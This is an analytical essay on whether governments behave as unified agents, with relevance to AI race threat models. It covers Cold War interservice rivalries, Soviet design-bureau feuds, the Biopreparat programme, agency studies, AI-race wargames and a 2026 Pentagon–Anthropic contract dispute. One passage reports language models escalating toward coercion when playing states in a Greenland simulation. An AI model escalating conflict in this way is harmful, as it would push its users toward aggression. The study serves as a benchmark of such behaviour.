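In February 1955 a panel of scientists advised President Eisenhower to develop an intermediate-range missile, which would be ready sooner than an intercontinental one. *Whose Role is it Anyway?* (Deveraux, 2021), a thesis by an Army major, recounts how Charles Wilson, the secretary of defence, then approved two missiles with a range of 1,500 miles. The Air Force would build Thor, and the Army and Navy would build Jupiter, for use on ships and as a fallback on land. Eisenhower agreed on 21 December "with some qualms". He suspected that the services had spent the autumn arguing about who would be in charge.

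The Army had no real use for such a missile. Its chief of staff, Maxwell Taylor, admitted to Eisenhower in April 1956 that the Army had no clear proposals for using Jupiter, and said the idea was to make use of experience with an earlier rocket. The Army did have Wernher von Braun's team of rocket engineers. In November 1956 Wilson gave all land-based missiles of this type to the Air Force and limited the Army to missiles with a range of up to 200 miles.

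Work on Jupiter continued despite the decision, and the argument became public. John Nickerson, an Army colonel, sent journalists a paper that attacked the decision and contained secrets, and a court martial convicted him. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Great Missile Hoax* compared the Army's publicity to a medicine show. Time reported that Wilson ordered a three-man committee in 1957 to merge the two missiles. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, Wilson's successor put both into production.

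Thor went to Britain, and Jupiter to Italy and Turkey, where it later became part of Kennedy's bargain with Khrushchev. The Army had designed Jupiter to travel by road so that it would be hard to hit. The Air Force, which now operated it, put it on fixed sites in the open, where it was useful mainly for striking first. Rivalry may not explain this choice, since the Air Force put its own Thor on fixed sites too.

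Duplication was expensive. The Navy and the Air Force had spent $200 million each on two very similar missiles, Regulus and Matador, according to Time's *The Big Miss in Missiles*. In 1957 nearly half of the Army's research and development budget went to missiles and nuclear weapons, and only 4.5% to new vehicles.

The Navy had left the Jupiter partnership. It disliked the idea of liquid rocket fuel on ships and wanted a much shorter missile. Its own design, Polaris, burned solid fuel and fitted inside a submarine. The first Polaris submarine went on patrol in November 1960, about three years ahead of the original schedule, but its missiles had a shorter range than the Navy had planned.

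### The case for letting them fight

Polaris is the favourite example of people who think rivalry between services speeds innovation. Harvey Sapolsky, the political scientist who wrote the programme's classic history, argues that the Navy built it because it feared losing the nuclear mission to the Air Force. The Wilson Quarterly's *Let 'Em Fight* gives two more of his reasons for wanting more rivalry. Civilian leaders learn more, because the Army and Air Force will tell them about weaknesses that the Navy keeps quiet about. Civilian leaders also have an easier time in policy fights, because generals and admirals are hard to overrule when they are united.

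Samuel Huntington's *Interservice Competition and the Political Roles of the Armed Services* made a related argument in 1961. Before the Second World War, each service had mostly struggled against civilians. Huntington thought that services busy fighting one another threatened civilian control less, although the usual remedy for their quarrels was to unify them further.

The best evidence is the comparison of two Navy missiles, Polaris and the much later Trident II, in *The politics of innovative military doctrine* (Cote, 1996). The Navy developed both when leaders were worried that a Soviet attack could destroy the Air Force's land-based weapons, and both were better than the alternatives of their time. Only Polaris changed American nuclear doctrine. Cote attributes this to different relations between the services, and concludes that civilian leaders can steer the rivalry to get new ideas.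 That may be right, but the Navy had been operating missile submarines for two decades by the time of Trident II, so there was less left to change. Wood (2026) also argues that more competition between the services is a promising way to reform them.

Polaris is weaker evidence than it looks, though. Firms hardly competed for work within the programme. The Atlantic Council notes that the Navy awarded almost all the development contracts without formal bidding, to the only firms it trusted to do the job. Rivalry explains why the Navy wanted the missile, but a small office with wide freedom to act, rather like Groves's, got it built. Much of the acceleration also came after Sputnik, when money and political support were plentiful. According to the Niskanen Center, Sapolsky was unsure how far the lessons of Polaris apply elsewhere.

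Michael Armacost wrote the main study of Thor and Jupiter, and Deveraux quotes him on both sides of the question. Armacost thought parallel projects were defensible when a technical problem urgently needed solving, since two teams learn faster than one. He also thought a secretary of defence with a better grasp of strategy could have clarified the dispute.

Whether rivalry helps depends largely on how much splitting the budget lowers each team's chance of success. Suppose one team with the whole budget has an 80% chance. If two teams split the money and each has a 60% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 84%, which is better than funding one team. If each has a 50% chance, the figure is 75%, which is worse. The break-even point is about 55% each, and all of these calculations assume that the teams fail independently. In the 1950s the United States could afford to fund Thor, Jupiter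 and Polaris properly, while the Soviet Union had fewer resources for rival programmes.

### Korolev against Glushko

The Soviet space programme's rockets came from rival design bureaus, whose chief designers competed for contracts and for allies in the Party, though from outside the programme looked like a state carrying out a plan. *Fighting Each Other* (Siddiqi, 2014) tells the story of the N-1, the rocket meant to take a cosmonaut to the Moon.

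Sergei Korolev, whose bureau had launched Sputnik, designed the rocket, and he needed engines from Valentin Glushko, the country's leading engine builder. They disagreed about fuel. Korolev wanted liquid oxygen and kerosene, which lift more for their weight, while Glushko wanted nitrogen tetroxide and a type of hydrazine. Glushko's propellants are toxic, but a missile can stand fuelled and ready with them for a long time, so the military was already buying engines that burned them.

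In July 1962 a commission set up on Khrushchev's orders spent two weeks on the question. The two sides produced very different cost estimates. Korolev put the initial investment at 8.1 million roubles for his choice and 18.9 million for Glushko's. The commission voted unanimously for Korolev, and Glushko refused to build the engines. Khrushchev invited both men and their wives to his dacha to make peace, but they did not reconcile. The job went to Nikolai Kuznetsov, an aircraft engine maker whose engines had never flown on a rocket.

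Glushko persisted, and joined another designer, Vladimir Chelomei, in proposing a rival Moon rocket. The government funded it while more than 500 organisations were working on the N-1, then cancelled the rival in 1968. Officials found it hard to say no because they often couldn't judge the engineering, and because Soviet missiles depended on Glushko's engines. Korolev and Glushko also cited American rockets to support opposite conclusions, and senior officials couldn't tell real American projects from journalists' guesses.

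Kuznetsov struggled to get his engines tested because Glushko's engines occupied most of the test stands. The N-1's first stage had 30 engines, and nobody ever fired the whole stage on the ground before a launch. All four launches, between February 1969 and November 1972, failed. The second destroyed a launch pad 17 days before Apollo 11 landed on the Moon. The Soviet lunar effort cost 4.5 billion roubles.

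The feud was only one cause. In *Why the Soviets Lost the Moon Race*, a shorter account for Smithsonian magazine, Siddiqi stresses that Khrushchev committed to a landing only in August 1964, more than three years after Kennedy, and that the programme was always short of money. Malinovsky, the defence minister during the missile crisis, told officers in 1965 that the country could not afford flights to the Moon. The Soviet Union would probably have lost the race even if the two designers had got on well. Korolev's choice of fuel was also defensible. Glushko himself proposed rockets with oxygen and kerosene engines when he took over Korolev's old bureau in 1974, and two of Kuznetsov's engines flew on an American rocket in 2013.

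NASA had a similar quarrel in the same summer. Von Braun, who by then worked at NASA's centre in Alabama, wanted to assemble the Moon ship in Earth orbit, while engineers in Houston wanted a small lander that would separate from the main ship in lunar orbit. In June 1962 von Braun gave way, but he stayed on the project and put his centre to work on the lander plan.

### A network that nobody quite refused

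The Soviet leadership never really decided on OGAS, a plan for a computer network to run the country's economy. In 1959 the military had helped to block an earlier proposal by Anatoly Kitov because it feared having to share information with civilian planners (the Longterm Wiki repeats this from histories of the project). Viktor Glushkov, a mathematician and computer scientist in Kyiv, proposed OGAS in 1962, and it reached the Politburo in 1970.

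Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, and Alexei Kosygin, the premier, had promised Glushkov their support, according to the New East Digital Archive. Neither attended the Politburo meeting on 1 October. Vasily Garbuzov, the finance minister, saw OGAS as a threat because it would belong to the Central Statistical Administration. The meeting ended with the plan "neither fully rejected nor approved", in the words of the historian Benjamin Peters, quoted in Danny Reviews' *How Not to Network a Nation*. The next Party congress backed only local systems, which in practice ended the plan.

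In *How Not to Network a Nation*, Peters (2016) blames infighting and unregulated competition for the Soviet Union's failure to build a national civilian computer network. He rules out technological backwardness, since the Soviet military had working networks. In the United States, by contrast, the state paid for the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet.

A simpler explanation is the price. P2P Foundation's *OGAS*, a wiki page and not a strong source, puts Glushkov's request at no less than 100 billion roubles, or about 22 times what the Moon programme cost. If that is roughly right, even a fully unified government might have refused, but it would have refused outright, and Glushkov could have spent the following years on other work.

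Sapolsky was arguing for rivalry that civilian leaders can control, so the Soviet cases don't refute him. They do suggest that control requires someone who can judge the proposals, choose between them, and make the loser stop or at least hand over its test stands. By that standard, the United States didn't do especially well with Thor and Jupiter either, but it could afford the duplication.

### A weapons programme inside a treaty

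In April 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons. At about the same time, its leaders approved what became the largest germ weapons programme in the world. The Federation of American Scientists estimated that, at its peak, the programme employed between 25,000 and 32,000 people, plus about 10,000 in Defence Ministry laboratories. Biopreparat, which claimed to be a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines, served as its cover.

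Some of the pressure came from scientists. According to Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who had impressed Brezhnev, persuaded the leadership that genetic engineering would produce better weapons. Former colleagues thought he cared little about weapons and wanted money and influence in Soviet biology, which had fallen far behind. He reportedly said that the Central Committee would give nothing for ten new drugs but full support for one weapon. Zilinskas thinks the General Staff made the final decision, but the official papers are still secret and the scientists he interviewed were too junior to have seen it made.

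Zilinskas also wrote a history of the programme with the arms control scholar Milton Leitenberg. Slides from a talk about their book at the University of Maryland (2013) describe three levels of secrecy. Each Biopreparat institute had a cover story that it did civilian research, and beneath that a second story that it worked on biological defence. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia with 4,200 staff, 30 people were cleared for the third level, which revealed that the work was for attack. Igor Domaradski, a senior scientist, thought any adult would have guessed the real purpose.

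How much Soviet diplomats knew about the programme depended on their rank and the date. Leitenberg and Zilinskas sum up the account of the treaty given by Arkady Shevchenko, a diplomat who defected in 1978, as "pure cynical deception" by the Defence Ministry and Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister. In 1990, after a defector told them about the programme, Britain and the United States protested privately. Ken Alibek, the deputy director of Biopreparat, took a draft reply to Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, who told him that he knew what Alibek did and that nothing in the draft was true. Karpov had already challenged the Defence Ministry in January, but the Foreign Ministry had backed down. Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister by then, also had trouble getting information. According to the slides, only four men knew everything: Mikhail Gorbachev, the defence minister, the head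 of the KGB and the Party secretary for the defence industry.

Gorbachev knew about the Soviet biological weapons programme but could not stop it. By November 1986 the Politburo was setting deadlines for destroying the stockpiles, but the military and Biopreparat kept getting extensions into 1990, and the advanced research never stopped. A memo to Gorbachev about the programme mixed facts with disinformation. In April 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, decreed an end to the programme and promised to fire four of the officials responsible, but never fired them. By 1994 the military and the arms industry were reversing whatever the diplomats agreed to.

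Under Brezhnev, the leaders chose to cheat, and keeping some officials ignorant helped them do it, much as Moscow had kept its ambassador in Washington ignorant in 1962. Under Gorbachev and Yeltsin, the programme outlived orders to close parts of it. It is hard to know how much Gorbachev wanted it closed, since he also lied about it to American and British leaders. Either cheating by leaders or a programme that continues despite their orders could defeat an AI agreement that relied on diplomats' assurances.

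The Americans had a small version of the same problem. After President Nixon gave up germ weapons in November 1969, an American deception operation fed Soviet intelligence the story that the United States had secretly kept a programme. The National Security Council found out only in mid-1971, when someone who had attended an FBI briefing told it. The story may have had no effect, since Leitenberg and Zilinskas found no sign of it in the Soviet documents they had seen. If it did have an effect, part of the American government was encouraging Moscow to break a treaty that another part was negotiating.

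### Two agencies with the same enemy

The CIA and the FBI lost track of two of the September 11 hijackers, although no minister was defending a budget. The CIA had watched the two men, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, at a meeting in Kuala Lumpur in January 2000, and it knew that Mihdhar had an American visa. An FBI agent on loan to the CIA drafted a message to tell his own headquarters, but a CIA officer told him to hold it, and it never went out. The two men then rented rooms in San Diego from an FBI informant, who told his handler only their first names.

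In June 2001 CIA and FBI officials met FBI investigators in New York and showed them photographs from Kuala Lumpur without explaining what the CIA knew about the men in them. Some of those present believed that legal rules separating intelligence from criminal cases prevented them from saying more. The 9/11 Commission found in 2004 that officials had widely misunderstood these rules as stricter than they were. When the FBI finally started to look for Mihdhar in late August, it gave the job to one inexperienced agent and allowed him 30 days. When a criminal investigator asked to join the search, the FBI refused, and the investigator wrote back that someday somebody would die.

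George Tenet was director of the CIA and nominally in charge of the intelligence agencies as a group. In December 1998 he wrote in a memo that "we are at war" with Osama bin Laden and that he wanted no resources or people spared. The 9/11 Commission found that the memo had little overall effect. Most of the intelligence budget belonged to the Defense Department, so Tenet had few ways of making other agencies comply.

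Amy Zegart counted 23 occasions on which the CIA or the FBI might have disrupted the September 11 plot. She blames the way the agencies were organised more than the people in them. She found that studies in the decade before the attacks made 340 recommendations for improving American intelligence, of which the government fully carried out 35. Such occasions are much easier to count afterwards, when one knows which two names mattered, and finding the two men might not have stopped the other 17 hijackers. Still, messages were missed, and in most cases officials were following what they took to be the rules, so jealousy between the agencies is only part of the explanation.

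Congress responded in 2004 by creating a director of national intelligence, and agencies began to share much more information. This also made large leaks easier. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a junior Army analyst in Iraq, copied about 250,000 diplomatic cables and gave them to WikiLeaks, and the State Department then cut back other agencies' access to its files.

### The cases side by side

The last column shows which test of a unified agent each programme most clearly failed. Polaris has its own row because it turned out so differently from the other two missiles.

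| Case | Structure | What the leader did | Result | Test failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | One boss, closed compartments | Backed him fully | Bomb in 34 months for about $2.2 billion; Soviet spies got in | Shared information, on purpose |
| Thor and Jupiter | Two services, one task | Approved both, then restricted the Army | Two similar missiles, both deployed | Common goals |
| Polaris | Rival services, one tight naval office | Approved it, then sped it up | On patrol three years early | Common goals, with a good result |
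| N-1 | Rival design bureaus | Chose a side, but the loser refused | Four failed launches | Faithful execution |
| OGAS | Rival ministries | Stayed away from the meeting | No national network | Common goals |
| Biopreparat | Secret programme hidden from most diplomats | Approved it; later leaders failed to end it | Two decades of treaty violations | Binding commitments, later faithful execution |
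| CIA and FBI | Separate agencies, same aim | Declared war on al-Qaeda in a memo | Missed two hijackers they could have found | Shared information |

This table is weak evidence that rivalry causes programmes to fail, because most large programmes have feuds. The CIA and the Air Force fought for years in the 1960s over who should run America's spy satellites, and the satellites kept improving. Historians write about the N-1 because it blew up, and they find feuding designers when they look for causes. The N-1 case is still more convincing than most because there is a specific mechanism, the missing engines and test stands, and because NASA provides a comparison from the summer of 1969.

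The other difficulty is that companies build most advanced AI. Groves also relied on companies, but DuPont built his plutonium plant for a fee of one dollar and was glad to leave the business after the war. An AI company owns its models and has customers worldwide, so it can refuse a government's orders more easily than Glushko could and has less to lose when an agency cancels a contract. The Soviet design bureaus may be the closest match in the table. They belonged to the state, but they depended on winning contracts, exaggerated what their systems could do, and told officials that the Americans were ahead.

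## Statistical studies, experiments and wargames

To measure how often disputes between agencies change what a government does, researchers need large samples that include uneventful years as well as famous cases. Most existing samples cover war rather than AI. The most detailed come from the United States during the Cold War, because the US government has declassified many more records of its meetings than China or Russia has.

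### How leaders arrange their advisers

Since 1945, states have fallen short of their goals in more than half of the international crises they started. In *Bureaucracies at War* (2024), the political scientist Tyler Jost blames many of these failures on the rules for how information moves between a leader and the diplomatic, military and intelligence agencies. He calls these rules national security institutions and sorts nearly all of them into three types.

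| Type | How information moves | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated | Agencies advise the leader together and can check each other's claims | India in its 2001–02 crisis with Pakistan | Well-informed officials can turn on the leader |
| Siloed | Each agency reports to the leader but can't see what the others report | Pakistan before the Kargil War of 1999 | The leader hears claims that no other agency has checked |
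| Fragmented | The leader decides without most of the agencies | India before its 1962 war with China | Officials know something important that never reaches the leader |

Jost classified the institutions of 152 countries from 1946 to 2015 and compared how the countries did in the crises they started. States with integrated institutions were significantly less likely to start a crisis in which they missed their main objectives. In *Uncertainty and Miscalculation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, a review of Jost's book, Mastro (2025) thinks the most valuable statistical result is that institutions predicted decisions in crises better than regime type did.

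Nearly two in five leaders, including Mao Zedong, changed their country's type while in office. *The Institutional Origins of Miscalculation in China's International Crises* (Jost 2023) uses the same three types to explain when China misjudges a crisis. In 1962 Mao still listened to his officials, and he avoided serious mistakes in a confrontation with the United States over Taiwan. By 1969 he no longer trusted them. He expected that ambushing Soviet troops on the border would lead Moscow to ease tensions, while some of his diplomats quietly doubted that the Soviet threat was so severe. A threat model that assumed China had a fixed ability to judge its rivals would have been wrong about one of these crises, even though Mao was in charge during both.

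The agencies of an integrated state can want different things. Jost thinks they help the leader partly because diplomats and soldiers see the world differently and criticize each other's arguments. A government can therefore do well on the test of shared information partly because its agencies disagree, and a rival that hears them arguing shouldn't assume that the leader is confused.

The main weakness of the study is that leaders choose their institutions and, by Jost's own account, shut out officials they fear. A leader that insecure might also start reckless crises for other reasons, such as a need to look strong at home, so what looks like an effect of institutions could be an effect of insecurity. Mastro also objects that the book's case studies treat information as clear and factual, when officials are often guessing too. This matters for AI because the foreign ministry, the army and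 the intelligence agencies may all be equally unsure how close a rival is to superintelligence, and debate among them won't supply information that none of them has.

### What departments tell the president

Jost's dataset describes the channels to the leader but not what officials say through them. In *Informing the Leader*, Schub (2022) studied 5,404 remarks and memos by 176 people, from 61 occasions from the Eisenhower to the Carter administration when a president considered using force. He sorted 475 passages by hand into military ones, about a rival's forces and weapons, and political ones, about its domestic politics, its resolve or what would follow a victory. He then trained a simple program on these passages to sort the rest, and it was 88% accurate in tests.

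State Department officials gave more political advice than Pentagon civilians and the Joint Chiefs did in the same crisis, scoring 0.16 higher on a scale from 0 (military) to 1 (political). They also used more words that expressed uncertainty, such as "possibility" or "unpredictable" (about 5.6% of their words, against 5.0% for everyone else). Before the American intervention in the Dominican Republic in 1965, for example, defence officials were certain that two divisions at most could stabilise the island, while a State Department official told President Johnson that the loyalties of troops outside the capital were still uncertain.

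Among civilian officials, Schub found little overall difference in aggressiveness between the State Department and the Pentagon. The Pentagon was more aggressive in 18 crises, State was more aggressive in 15, and there was no real difference in 28. In 1969 the secretary of state opposed bombing Cambodia and the secretary of defence approved of it. Three years later the same two men swapped positions on using B-52 bombers against Hanoi and Haiphong.

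This agrees with Welch's finding that officials' posts are a weak guide to their opinions, but 33 disagreements is a small sample, compatible with the Pentagon being the more aggressive side in between about 36% and 72% of such disputes. Schub also left generals and admirals out of this comparison, and he thinks posts may matter more outside crises, when leaders pay less attention.

If the pattern carries over to AI, a president considering sabotage of a foreign data centre would hear confident reports from the military about its chips and power lines, and doubtful ones from the diplomats about the rival's reaction. Leaving the diplomats out would make the plan look safer, but the risk would be the same. Schub suggests something similar happened before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when President Bush sidelined the State Department.

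The measure of uncertainty is the weakest part of the study. A gap of about six words in a thousand could come from real doubt or from diplomats' habits of speech, and Schub's attempt to separate the two is too imprecise to show which. He also measured what presidents heard but not how they used it.

### From advice to decisions

In *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making*, Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2024) studied both the advice presidents received and the decisions that followed. They collected records of 2,685 foreign policy meetings that American presidents held between 1947 and 1988. The meetings produced 950 decisions about adversaries, of which 702 were conflictual, from making threats to using force, and 248 were cooperative.

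The researchers also needed to identify the hawks without relying on the decisions they were trying to explain. They used old surveys in which members of the Cold War foreign policy elite had answered 15 questions on topics such as containing communism by force. They trained a model to predict the answers from facts such as party, education and military service, then used it to score each of the 1,134 people in the meetings.

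Presidents seemed to want advice. In a sample of the meetings, they asked for information or opinions in about a third of their remarks, and 64% of the meetings included some disagreement. Meetings also produced more conflictual decisions when hawks talked more. The predicted number of such decisions rises from 0.14 per meeting with the most dovish advisers to 0.42 with the most hawkish, though an ordinary change of staff would matter much less.

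The president's own score made almost no difference, with 0.26 conflictual decisions per meeting for the most dovish president and 0.28 for the most hawkish. This is weak evidence against Krasner's view that presidents dominate, because the study covers only eight presidents and Eisenhower's administration made 44% of the decisions. The mix of advisers is better evidence against his view. Krasner expected presidents to choose people who shared their values, but most of the variation in hawkishness was among people who worked for the same president, and only 4 to 18% was between administrations.

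A president who already leans towards force might invite hawks to the meeting, which would produce the same pattern. Jost and colleagues therefore controlled for the subject of each meeting. They also ran a separate test without the meetings, counting the military disputes that the United States entered each month. Months with more hawkish senior advisers still had more disputes. Invitations can't explain that result, but appointments might, because a president who expects trouble can appoint a hawk in advance.

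The same regressions complicate Schub's result about posts. With the advisers' hawkishness held constant, each extra participant from the Defense Department was associated with about 14% more conflictual decisions, and each extra one from an intelligence agency with about 38% more. The researchers included these participant counts only as controls. The most likely explanation is that presidents call in defense and intelligence officials when they are already thinking about force.

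The president still made the decisions, so none of this is evidence of disobedience. A modeller could account for these findings by keeping one player per country and letting that player's attitude to conflict change with its staff. The records also cover only the top of the government. In *Bureaucratic Influence in International Politics*, Clark, Dolan and Jost (2025) welcome the new data on officials but note that some groups remain understudied. People who test AI models or run cyber units would rarely brief a president, so studies like these would mostly miss them.

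### Whether groups correct their members' mistakes

One reason to treat a state as a rational agent is that many people discuss its important decisions and can catch each other's errors. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) tested whether groups correct three biases that make conflict more likely. People think less of an offer because a rival made it (reactive devaluation). They take bigger risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain. They tend to assume that a rival meant to do whatever it did (intentionality bias).

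In three large experiments, groups were as biased as individuals. Groups with a leader did not differ significantly in bias from groups whose members decided as equals. Diverse groups were about as biased as more uniform ones, with a slightly higher risk of dissent.

Discussion may not correct a bias that advisers share, because averaging their estimates reduces only the random errors. Suppose each adviser overestimates the chance that a rival caused a power cut at a data centre by 20 percentage points on average, with random errors of 15 points on top. Averaging the estimates of nine independent advisers cuts the random error to 5 points (15 divided by the square root of 9) but leaves the 20-point overestimate, so the group becomes more confident in the same wrong answer.

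These results lend some support to modelling states as single agents. If a group has the same biases as its members, a modeller can treat a cabinet as one biased person, and Kertzer and colleagues suggest that generalising from individuals to groups may be less of a problem than some critics think. But the experiments resemble a cabinet meeting more than a bureaucracy, because the volunteers had no agencies to defend and had not spent years keeping secrets from one another.

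### Seeing a rival as more united than it is

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Robert Jervis argued that governments tend to see other states as more centralised, and their actions as more planned, than they are. Officials know about the muddle in their own government because they work in it, but they see only its results in a foreign one. Jervis supported this with historical examples rather than a systematic test.

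The experiments on the intentionality bias come close to testing Jervis's claim, but they address a slightly different question. In the missile crisis, Kennedy's advisers were right that the shot at the U-2 was deliberate but wrong about who had ordered it, and they read Khrushchev's second letter as a sign of a division that didn't exist. To test the claim directly, researchers could show officials real incidents in which the archives reveal who gave the order, and ask them to guess who it was.

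If Jervis was right, the unified-agent assumption could accurately describe how American officials think about China even if it describes China poorly. A threat model meant to predict what the United States will do should then include the officials' mistaken view, because they will act on it.

Division can also garble the messages a government sends. Casler and Jost (2025), in *Lost in Transmission*, studied India's negotiations with China in 1962 and with Pakistan in 1965, before and after India reformed its institutions, using sources from six countries. They argue that a sender's own bureaucracy can degrade a signal before the rival receives it. Two cases from one country are thin evidence, but together with Jervis's claim they are worrying for MAIM, which depends on threats that the other side understands. A badly coordinated government might send a confused warning to a rival that reads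 every detail as deliberate.

### AI races played by people

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about a race to build transformative AI. Governments and companies are separate players, so the American president might face Google and Microsoft as well as China. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues draw lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, which lasted almost 200 hours in total.

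Some of what happened could not have happened in a game between two countries. Companies told governments they cared about safety but often gave it low priority internally. American companies argued with American leaders about autonomous weapons, then usually struck a deal over policy or resources. Governments reacted slowly and were generally still catching up with the previous generation of AI.

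As the games went on, however, the two-country picture became more accurate. Companies typically lined up with their own governments, and the losing bloc often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its system. This is roughly the attack that MAIM threatens, but the prospect of it had not prevented the race in these games. Cooperation usually came only when a government took charge of its companies. Nationalisation was easier for China, while the United States found it easier to partner with companies. Deception was common even when players agreed to slow down and work on safety.

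The facilitators also found that elections disrupted American strategy, while China was generally more consistent in its efforts to reduce risk. The real countries may differ in this way, or the result may reflect the misperception Jervis described, since players who think of China as a single actor will play it as one. Even American players had trouble switching between a Democratic and a Republican president, so they probably could not improvise the rivalries inside a Chinese ministry.

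The evidence comes from structured interviews in which a specialist asked three people who ran the games what they remembered. It is useful for finding possibilities that a modeller has missed, such as a company misleading its own government, but not for estimating how likely they are. The games separate each country's government from its companies but treat the government as one player, so they leave out cases such as a spy agency ignoring the president.

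### Countries played by language models

Games between people are too slow to provide large samples, so researchers have begun to use language models as players. Adl and Williams (2026), in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, ran 3,604 games about the American campaign to acquire Greenland. Eight models played the roles of the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada. Adl and Williams then used 108,120 moves to infer each model's preferences, such as the weight it gave to material gain, fairness, norms and keeping its commitments.

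All eight models became more aggressive when the prompt presented American coercion as a real possibility. In the English-language games, prompts that stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination returned escalation to near its usual level. The United States acquired Greenland peacefully in 1.9% of games, and only three of the eight models ever achieved this.

Adl and Williams rightly present the study as a benchmark of how language models behave. Using it as evidence about whether states are unified would be circular. A single model with a single role has one set of instructions, knows everything its side knows, and has no subordinates who can ignore its orders or break its promises. It therefore comes close to passing all four tests of a unified agent before the game starts. The fitted preferences can't reveal a divided government because the design can't represent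 one.

NATO is the oddest player, because Adl and Williams are interested in why each member hopes another will stand up to Washington, yet a single model plays the whole alliance. They also treat five American attempts to gain control of Greenland or more access to it, from the 1860s to 2025, as signs of one stable set of preferences, although different administrations made the attempts.

Their own history of the dispute includes an event that would be hard to reproduce with this design. During the German occupation of Denmark, the Danish ambassador in Washington, Henrik Kauffmann, signed an agreement that let American forces operate in Greenland. The government in Copenhagen rejected it but couldn't reverse it. An occupied country is an extreme case, but if a single model plays Denmark, the ambassador and his government can't disagree.

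The study treats Greenland and Denmark as separate players, and researchers could split states into agencies in the same way. They could run each scenario once with one model per country and once with several models per country, playing the leader, the diplomats, the cyber force and the main AI laboratory. Each of these models would have private information and could delay or ignore an order. Comparing the two versions would show how much the unified-agent assumption changes the simulated outcome.

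If dividing the countries raised the share of games that escalated from 20% to 30%, about 290 games with the division and 290 without it would give an 80% chance of detecting the change. Human players would need about 50 years to play that many at the pace of Intelligence Rising.

If the simulated countries were divided into agencies, four copies of one model might agree more easily than four real agencies, and a model playing a general might imitate what people have written about generals. Schub's crises could be used to test for such imitation. If the simulated defence secretary were almost always more aggressive than the secretary of state, the model would be repeating a stereotype, since the Pentagon's civilians were the more aggressive side in only 18 of the 61 crises.

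## United States agencies and frontier AI in 2025 and 2026

In 2026 the Pentagon tried to remove Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, from its systems, while other agencies, including the Pentagon's own NSA, kept asking for the company's products. Records of such disputes usually stay secret for decades, but Anthropic sued, and the government had to file emails, memos and internal instructions in court. Outsiders can therefore examine unusually early whether American agencies act as a unified agent on AI.

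### A contract with two exceptions

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts the history, most of which neither side disputes. The Pentagon's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for top secret work. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. A month later the General Services Administration, which buys for the rest of the government, arranged to offer Claude to all three branches.

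The military's terms were looser than the commercial ones. They allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical way to enforce them.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, a new military platform, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defence, ordered that every AI contract include such a clause. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

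Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave mainly technical reasons for keeping the limits. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake would be. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to cover, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its users intended. Anthropic also said that dropping the limits would betray its founding purpose. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

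Hegseth objected to Anthropic deciding how the military could use its AI, pointing out that Raytheon doesn't tell the military how to use the missiles it makes, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, an August 2026 New York Times report reprinted by The Philadelphia Inquirer. Officials complained that Anthropic had started with 25 pages of restrictions and had proposed that the military call the company in real time whenever it needed an exception, which they saw as a veto over operations. They were also worried because an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in one operation, although Amodei assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

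Both positions make sense. A commander can't easily plan operations that depend on a supplier's consent, and a supplier that thinks its product will fail at a task has good reason to say so.

Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept his terms. He said that if it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The court later noted that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

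Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that Anthropic was a supply chain risk and that no military contractor could do business with it, and he called the decision final.

### Obeying a social media post

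A supply chain risk designation is a formal government finding that a supplier poses a security risk, and it restricts the use of that supplier's products. Congress created the military's version in 2010 mainly to guard against hostile outsiders. The Pentagon's instructions for using it mention foreign intelligence services and terrorists.

Federal agencies began complying with the president's post the same day, a Friday. The General Services Administration suspended all Anthropic models on the platform it runs for other agencies, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude. State Department staff received an internal message to cancel everything with Anthropic "ASAP". The following week the Treasury cut off access, and the agency responsible for nuclear weapons told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Claude. The agencies were acting on the post alone; according to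 Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a law firm's note from that spring, the government had still not issued any general instructions for carrying it out.

NASA and the Departments of Commerce and Veterans Affairs took only interim steps, and Anthropic conceded in court that it had no evidence of any action by the Federal Reserve Board or the Executive Office of the President. Some of these bodies may have had little to remove.

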